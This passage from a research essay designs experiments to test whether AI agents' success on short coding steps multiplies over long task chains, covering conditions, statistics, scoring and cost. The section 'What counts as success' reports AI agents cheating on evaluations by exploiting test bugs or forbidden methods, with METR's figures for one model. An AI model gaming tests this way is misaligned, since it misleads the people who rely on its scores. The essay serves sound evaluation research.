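The steps also have to depend on one another. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running the reference solution for a late step without the earlier steps and requiring it to fail. If an agent could print discounts on receipts without the earlier steps, the list would be closer to a batch of separate jobs.

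A pilot can show which steps are suitable, but the isolated success rates should come from new runs. Some passes in the pilot will be luck, so reusing them would make the predicted success rate for the chain too high and the chain look worse than it is. Jin and colleagues kept only chains in which one model, Qwen3.7-Max, solved more than half of the bugs from a corrected state. That model was not among the seven they went on to test, which reduces the problem, but the selection could still favour bugs that are easiest from a corrected state. Meyerson and colleagues avoided this kind of selection in their Hanoi experiment by estimating the error rate on a random sample of moves before the full run.

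Chain lengths could start at 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps and keep doubling. With an isolated rate of 98%, the multiplication rule predicts success rates of 98%, 96%, 92% and 85%, then 72% at 16 steps and 52% at 32. With an isolated rate of 99.9%, the predicted rate is 97% at 32 steps and doesn't fall to 50% until about 700. The chains should be long enough that the predicted rate is well below 100%, but not so long that it is close to zero, because results at either extreme reveal little.

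One long run also gives results for shorter chains, since the first eight steps of a 32-step run are an eight-step chain. But later steps may be harder in themselves, so some runs should start in the middle, for example by giving the agent steps 17 to 24 from a corrected state.

### Four conditions and an open task

In the corrected-state condition, researchers put the reference solution in place before every step and start a new session. This gives the isolated success rates. In the own-state condition, the agent works through the list in one session, building on its own code. The third condition keeps the agent's code but starts a new session for each step, so the agent can see its earlier work only in the files. The fourth adds a check to the own-state condition. If a step fails the check, the code is restored and the agent can try again, up to three attempts in total.

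The model, tools, instructions, limits on each step and hidden tests stay the same throughout. The agent continues after a failed step, because the later steps show how well it copes with broken code. For each chain, researchers record whether every step passed when the agent submitted it and whether the finished program passes all the tests. The multiplication rule predicts the first result. The second also counts as successes the chains in which the agent made an early mistake and repaired it later.

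The check can't use the hidden tests, because they define what counts as a failure and it would catch every one. It could use the project's ordinary tests instead. Running the check on the results of the isolated steps would show how many failures it catches and how much correct work it rejects. Both figures go into the retry formula to predict the chain's success with a check.

Finally, the agent gets a single goal, with no list of steps, for a different project that takes people equally long. Skilled people have to time both projects. The open-ended project will involve less coding than the twenty listed steps, because people spend part of the hour planning. Researchers could also give the agent the listed project as a single goal, which would take people longer but end in the same program.

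| Comparison | Premise it isolates |
|---|---|
| Single steps from a corrected state, against a target such as 99% | Agents almost always succeed at short tasks |
| Product of the isolated rates and success of the own-state chain | Success rates multiply |
| Corrected state and own state, both with a new session for each step | A step is no harder on top of the agent's own work |
| Own state in one session and in new sessions | A step is no harder with a record of earlier work in view |
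| Own state with and without a check | Checks catch failures and the agent can repair them |
| Listed steps and a single goal | The agent can find the steps itself |

Comparing one session with several doesn't show whether a difference comes from the length of the record or the errors in it. Researchers could separate these effects by replacing the agent's record with one from a run without mistakes, as Sinha and colleagues did with running totals.

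### What existing studies already cover

Jin and colleagues come closest to the first three conditions. They assembled 100 chains of real bugs, with 304 bugs in total, from 54 Python projects, and tested seven models with three ways of managing context. The models fixed 58.9% of bugs on average when the developers' fixes had been applied to all earlier bugs. When the models worked from their own earlier code, they fixed 36.5% with a new session for each bug and 36.9% when they kept the conversation. So the inherited code caused the drop, and keeping the conversation made almost no difference on average. The conversation might have helped the models remember the project but also distracted them with earlier mistakes, with the two effects cancelling out.

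The share of chains in which a model fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% with corrected code to 17.0% with the model's own code and new sessions. We should expect a smaller drop because a chain that has already failed can't fail again, so most of the lost fixes were probably in chains that would have contained a failure anyway. Reporting only the per-bug rate would make the multiplication rule look much worse than it did here, and reporting only complete chains would miss most of the lost fixes.

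Peng and colleagues point out that 318 of 663 later failures in this benchmark were on bugs that the same systems had fixed when they started from a corrected state. Inherited code may not have caused all 318, because an agent that fixes a bug once may fail on a second attempt from the same state. The corrected-state condition therefore needs repeated runs too.

Wan and colleagues compared the multiplication rule directly with the results of 19 models on simulated web services, where an agent might have to renew an expired login or correct a rejected request. The models passed 92.9% of single tasks. On chains of 20 tasks, excluding chains that no model could pass, they succeeded 74.4% of the time, while the product of the single-task rates was 41.4%. On chains of two, the product was 84.4% and the models succeeded 84.3% of the time.

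The chain and the single tasks were scored differently, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that chains are easier than the rule predicts. An agent received one condensed goal for the whole chain, and the scorer checked only the last task and the earlier results it depended on. Successful runs on 20-task chains used a median of only 14 calls to the services, so agents could evidently skip much of the work. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that this selective scoring explains part of the gap. They think the rest comes from models doing consistently well or badly within one simulated service, but they can't tell from their data how much each contributes.

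Other studies cover smaller parts of the design. *SWE-Residual* (2026) gives an agent code that another agent submitted as finished but that still fails the tests, and compares the result with a clean start on the same task. This tests how faulty inherited code affects a repeat of the same task rather than the next step. Orlanski and colleagues left out a corrected-state condition because replacing the agent's code would remove the effect they wanted to study. For the same reason, comparing results with and without the replacement would help measure that effect.

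A corrected-state condition can easily change more than the correctness of the state. *Take It From Here* (2026) compares agents that reconstruct a project's requirements from its history with agents that receive the correct requirements. Both groups have the same tools, budgets and tests, but the correct requirements also come in a different form, so correctness alone may not explain a better result.

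For the open task, *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) shows that a list does not always help. Models had to carry out a data analysis, either from one prompt with all the instructions or in separate steps that each produced a script. Gemini Flash 3 completed 100% of runs with one prompt and 0% with separate steps. Dividing the work created a handover between scripts, where the model mishandled a file path at step 2 every time.

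### A worked example with 20 steps

Suppose researchers run each of 20 steps alone 200 times, and the agent succeeds 98% of the time on each. The predicted success rate for the chain is 0.98²⁰, or 66.8%. The researchers then run the full chain 200 times in the own-state condition, and all 20 steps pass in 90 of those runs, or 45%.

Both rates are estimates, so the gap between them is uncertain. The standard error of the observed rate is

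$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45\times 0.55}{200}} = 0.0352$$

For the prediction, the uncertainty in all 20 isolated rates has to be combined. The usual approximation for a product is

$$0.668\times\sqrt{20\times\frac{0.02}{200\times 0.98}} = 0.0302$$

The gap divided by its standard error is then

$$\frac{0.668-0.450}{\sqrt{0.0352^2+0.0302^2}} = \frac{0.218}{0.0463}\approx 4.7$$

A gap of 4.7 standard errors is very unlikely to be due to chance. The horizon residual is 0.39, which is 4.4 standard errors from zero according to Peng and colleagues' formula for its uncertainty. The two figures differ slightly because both methods are approximate.

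A 45% success rate over 20 steps implies an average success rate of about 96.1% per step, given that the earlier steps passed. The failure rate per step has therefore roughly doubled, from 2% to 3.9%. That difference would go unnoticed in a small test of single steps, but over 20 steps it reduces the number of successes by about a third.

The number of isolated runs matters as much as the number of chain runs. With ten runs of each step instead of 200, the standard error of the prediction would be 13.5 percentage points, and the same gap would be only 1.6 standard errors. Smaller gaps also take more runs to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 335 runs each of the chain and every step. For a 5-point gap, they would need about 1,300. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds the same fourfold increase for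 whole benchmarks, where detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

Even a clear gap wouldn't prove that the steps became harder. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying their success rates gives 25%. But if both steps need heads, the pair succeeds 50% of the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, the pair never succeeds. An agent's design choice in step 1 could act like the coin toss by making several later steps all easy or all hard.

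To see where a gap arises, researchers can compare each step's success rate in isolation with its success rate in chains that have not yet failed. Later steps have less data, since only about 94 of the 200 chains in the example would reach step 20 without a failure. Peng and colleagues also warn that a problem may appear at one step but start at an earlier one.

### Correlated runs and rare failures

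If all 200 runs are fresh attempts at the discount-code chain, they are independent, but the result applies only to that chain. To learn about software work more generally, researchers would do better to run 20 chains from different projects ten times each. If runs of the same chain had a correlation of two-thirds, as GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggest, these 200 runs would contain about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the standard error of the observed rate would rise from 3.5 to 9.3 percentage points.

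Comparing each chain with its own prediction recovers some of this loss. A hard chain tends to have both a low predicted rate and a low observed rate, so the gap between them should vary less from chain to chain than either rate does. For each chain, researchers should multiply the isolated success rates of its steps and calculate the gap, then average the gaps over all chains. With only ten isolated runs per step, the prediction for any one chain is very rough, but the errors partly cancel over 20 chains.

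*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) tested models five times on each of 15 tasks and found that treating the attempts as independent typically makes intervals about 1.5 times too narrow. Wan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on 20-task chains 55 times, but in only 11 simulated services. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs, with a 90% interval from 45.5% to 90.9%. That interval is about twice as wide as it would be if the runs were independent.

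Chains from the same project resemble one another, so the number of projects also matters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that evaluations often draw on only 2 to 10 sources, and that with so few, the standard correction for related tasks underestimates the error. Researchers can use a pilot to estimate how similar results are within a project before deciding how many projects they need.

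Another problem is that a step that rarely fails may show no failures in testing. At 98% success, 200 isolated runs produce about four failures per step, but there is a 30% chance that at least one of the 20 steps shows none. The formula above then treats that step's success rate as exactly 100%, even though 200 successes can't rule out occasional failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such formulas are unreliable below a few hundred data points. For related questions, it uses a beta-binomial model, which assumes that success rates vary between groups of questions and estimates how much. A similar model could use data from the other steps to help estimate the success rate of a step with no failures.

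Testing more reliable agents takes many more tasks. If an agent fails once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will produce one failure on average. Distinguishing METR's success curve from the Weibull curve at such low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, preferably independent ones.

### What counts as success

Kwa and colleagues warn that measuring time horizons at 95% or 98% success requires very large, representative sets of tasks with almost no scoring errors. A comparison within one chain is less demanding because it uses the same steps on both sides and doesn't require measuring a time horizon. But scoring errors can still produce a gap where no real one exists.

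Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the tests wrongly reject 1% of correct work at random. Its measured success rate on isolated steps would be 99%, so the rule would predict 81.8% for a 20-step chain. If researchers scored only the finished program, the chain would pass 99% of the time and appear to beat the prediction by 17 points. If they scored every step in both conditions, the test errors would affect the prediction and the result equally.

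Before testing any agent, Wan and colleagues checked that their scorer failed an empty attempt, passed the reference solution and failed a solution whose evidence they had corrupted. A reviewer then tried to fool the scorer and found six ways to do it. When the researchers joined the steps together, the scorer for 18 of the 226 chains checked intermediate steps that the condensed instructions didn't mention, and no model ever passed those chains. Including them lowered success on 20-task chains from 74.4% to 60.9%.

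The definition of success matters even more when agents cheat. METR (2026) counts an agent as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard scaffold. The table shows the model's 50% time horizon under three ways of counting the runs in which it cheated.

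| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, though they come from the same runs. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon.

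Chains would make this problem worse because each step is another opportunity to cheat. If an agent cheats on 1% of steps, about 18% of its 20-step chains contain at least one instance. Discarding those chains would remove far more long chains than short ones, and the remaining chains would not be typical. In the worked example, suppose 30 of the 90 successful chains involved cheating and no failed ones did. The success rate would be 45% if researchers counted those 30 as successes, 30% if they counted them as failures and 35% if they discarded them. Counting cheating as failure, in both isolated runs and chains, makes the most sense for testing whether agents can do the work. Researchers should choose the rule before they see the results and also report the other two figures.

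### Cost

The four conditions require about 16,000 step attempts per model, not counting retries or the open task. GPT-5.5 cost Jin and colleagues about $6 per chain of roughly three bugs, or about $2 per step, so 16,000 attempts would cost around $32,000. But the same model cost Wan and colleagues only 17 cents for a 20-task chain, which would bring the total to less than $140. The cost of three-minute coding steps would probably fall in between. Chains for very reliable agents cost much more, since 200 runs of a 700-step chain contain 140,000 steps.

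People's time may be the larger expense. Twenty chains of 20 steps require 400 sets of instructions and tests. Timing three people who already know the code on every three-minute step takes about 60 hours, and the 20 open tasks take another 60. Someone also has to review suspicious runs. According to METR, about 1,000 runs should in theory take a day, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because systems break and several people review possible cheating.

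A team with less money could start with the isolated steps and the own-state chain, which need only half of the 16,000 attempts. The other conditions mainly help explain a gap, so the team could add them if it finds one. It should run the open task in any case, because an agent that follows a list perfectly may still be unable to write one.

### Possible outcomes

The outcomes below apply when the differences are larger than the margin of error and the predicted rate is not close to zero or 100%.

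| Outcome | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| Isolated steps succeed clearly less than 99% of the time | Near-perfect scores on SWAA don't carry over to short steps in real projects, and long chains will usually fail without checks. |
| The own-state chain succeeds about as often as predicted | The multiplication rule is a good guide for these steps. Agents can complete longer chains if their isolated failure rate falls. |
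| The chain does worse than predicted, but new sessions close the gap | The record of earlier work causes the extra failures. Restarting the agent between steps should help. |
| The chain does worse than predicted, even with new sessions | Faults that passed the tests, or design choices that suit some steps and not others, cause the extra failures. Better tests or a better structure for the code may help. |
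| New sessions make the chain do worse | The agent benefits from remembering its earlier work, and restarting it has a cost. |
| The chain does better than predicted | Success on one step goes with success on others, or the agent benefits from its earlier work. Researchers should first rule out looser scoring in the chain. |
| A check raises success about as much as the retry formula predicts | Most failures are random and repairable, so the success rate of a single attempt matters less. |
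| A check catches failures but success barely rises | The agent repeats the same mistakes. It needs a different method or outside help, not more attempts. |
| The agent completes the listed steps but not the open task | Finding the steps is the main obstacle. Success on short tasks is informative only when someone else divides the work. |
| The agent does better on the open task than on the listed steps | The supplied division makes the work harder, or the list has stricter scoring. |
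| The agent completes both reliably, in many projects | Success on short tasks carries over to long workflows of this kind, at least up to the lengths tested. |
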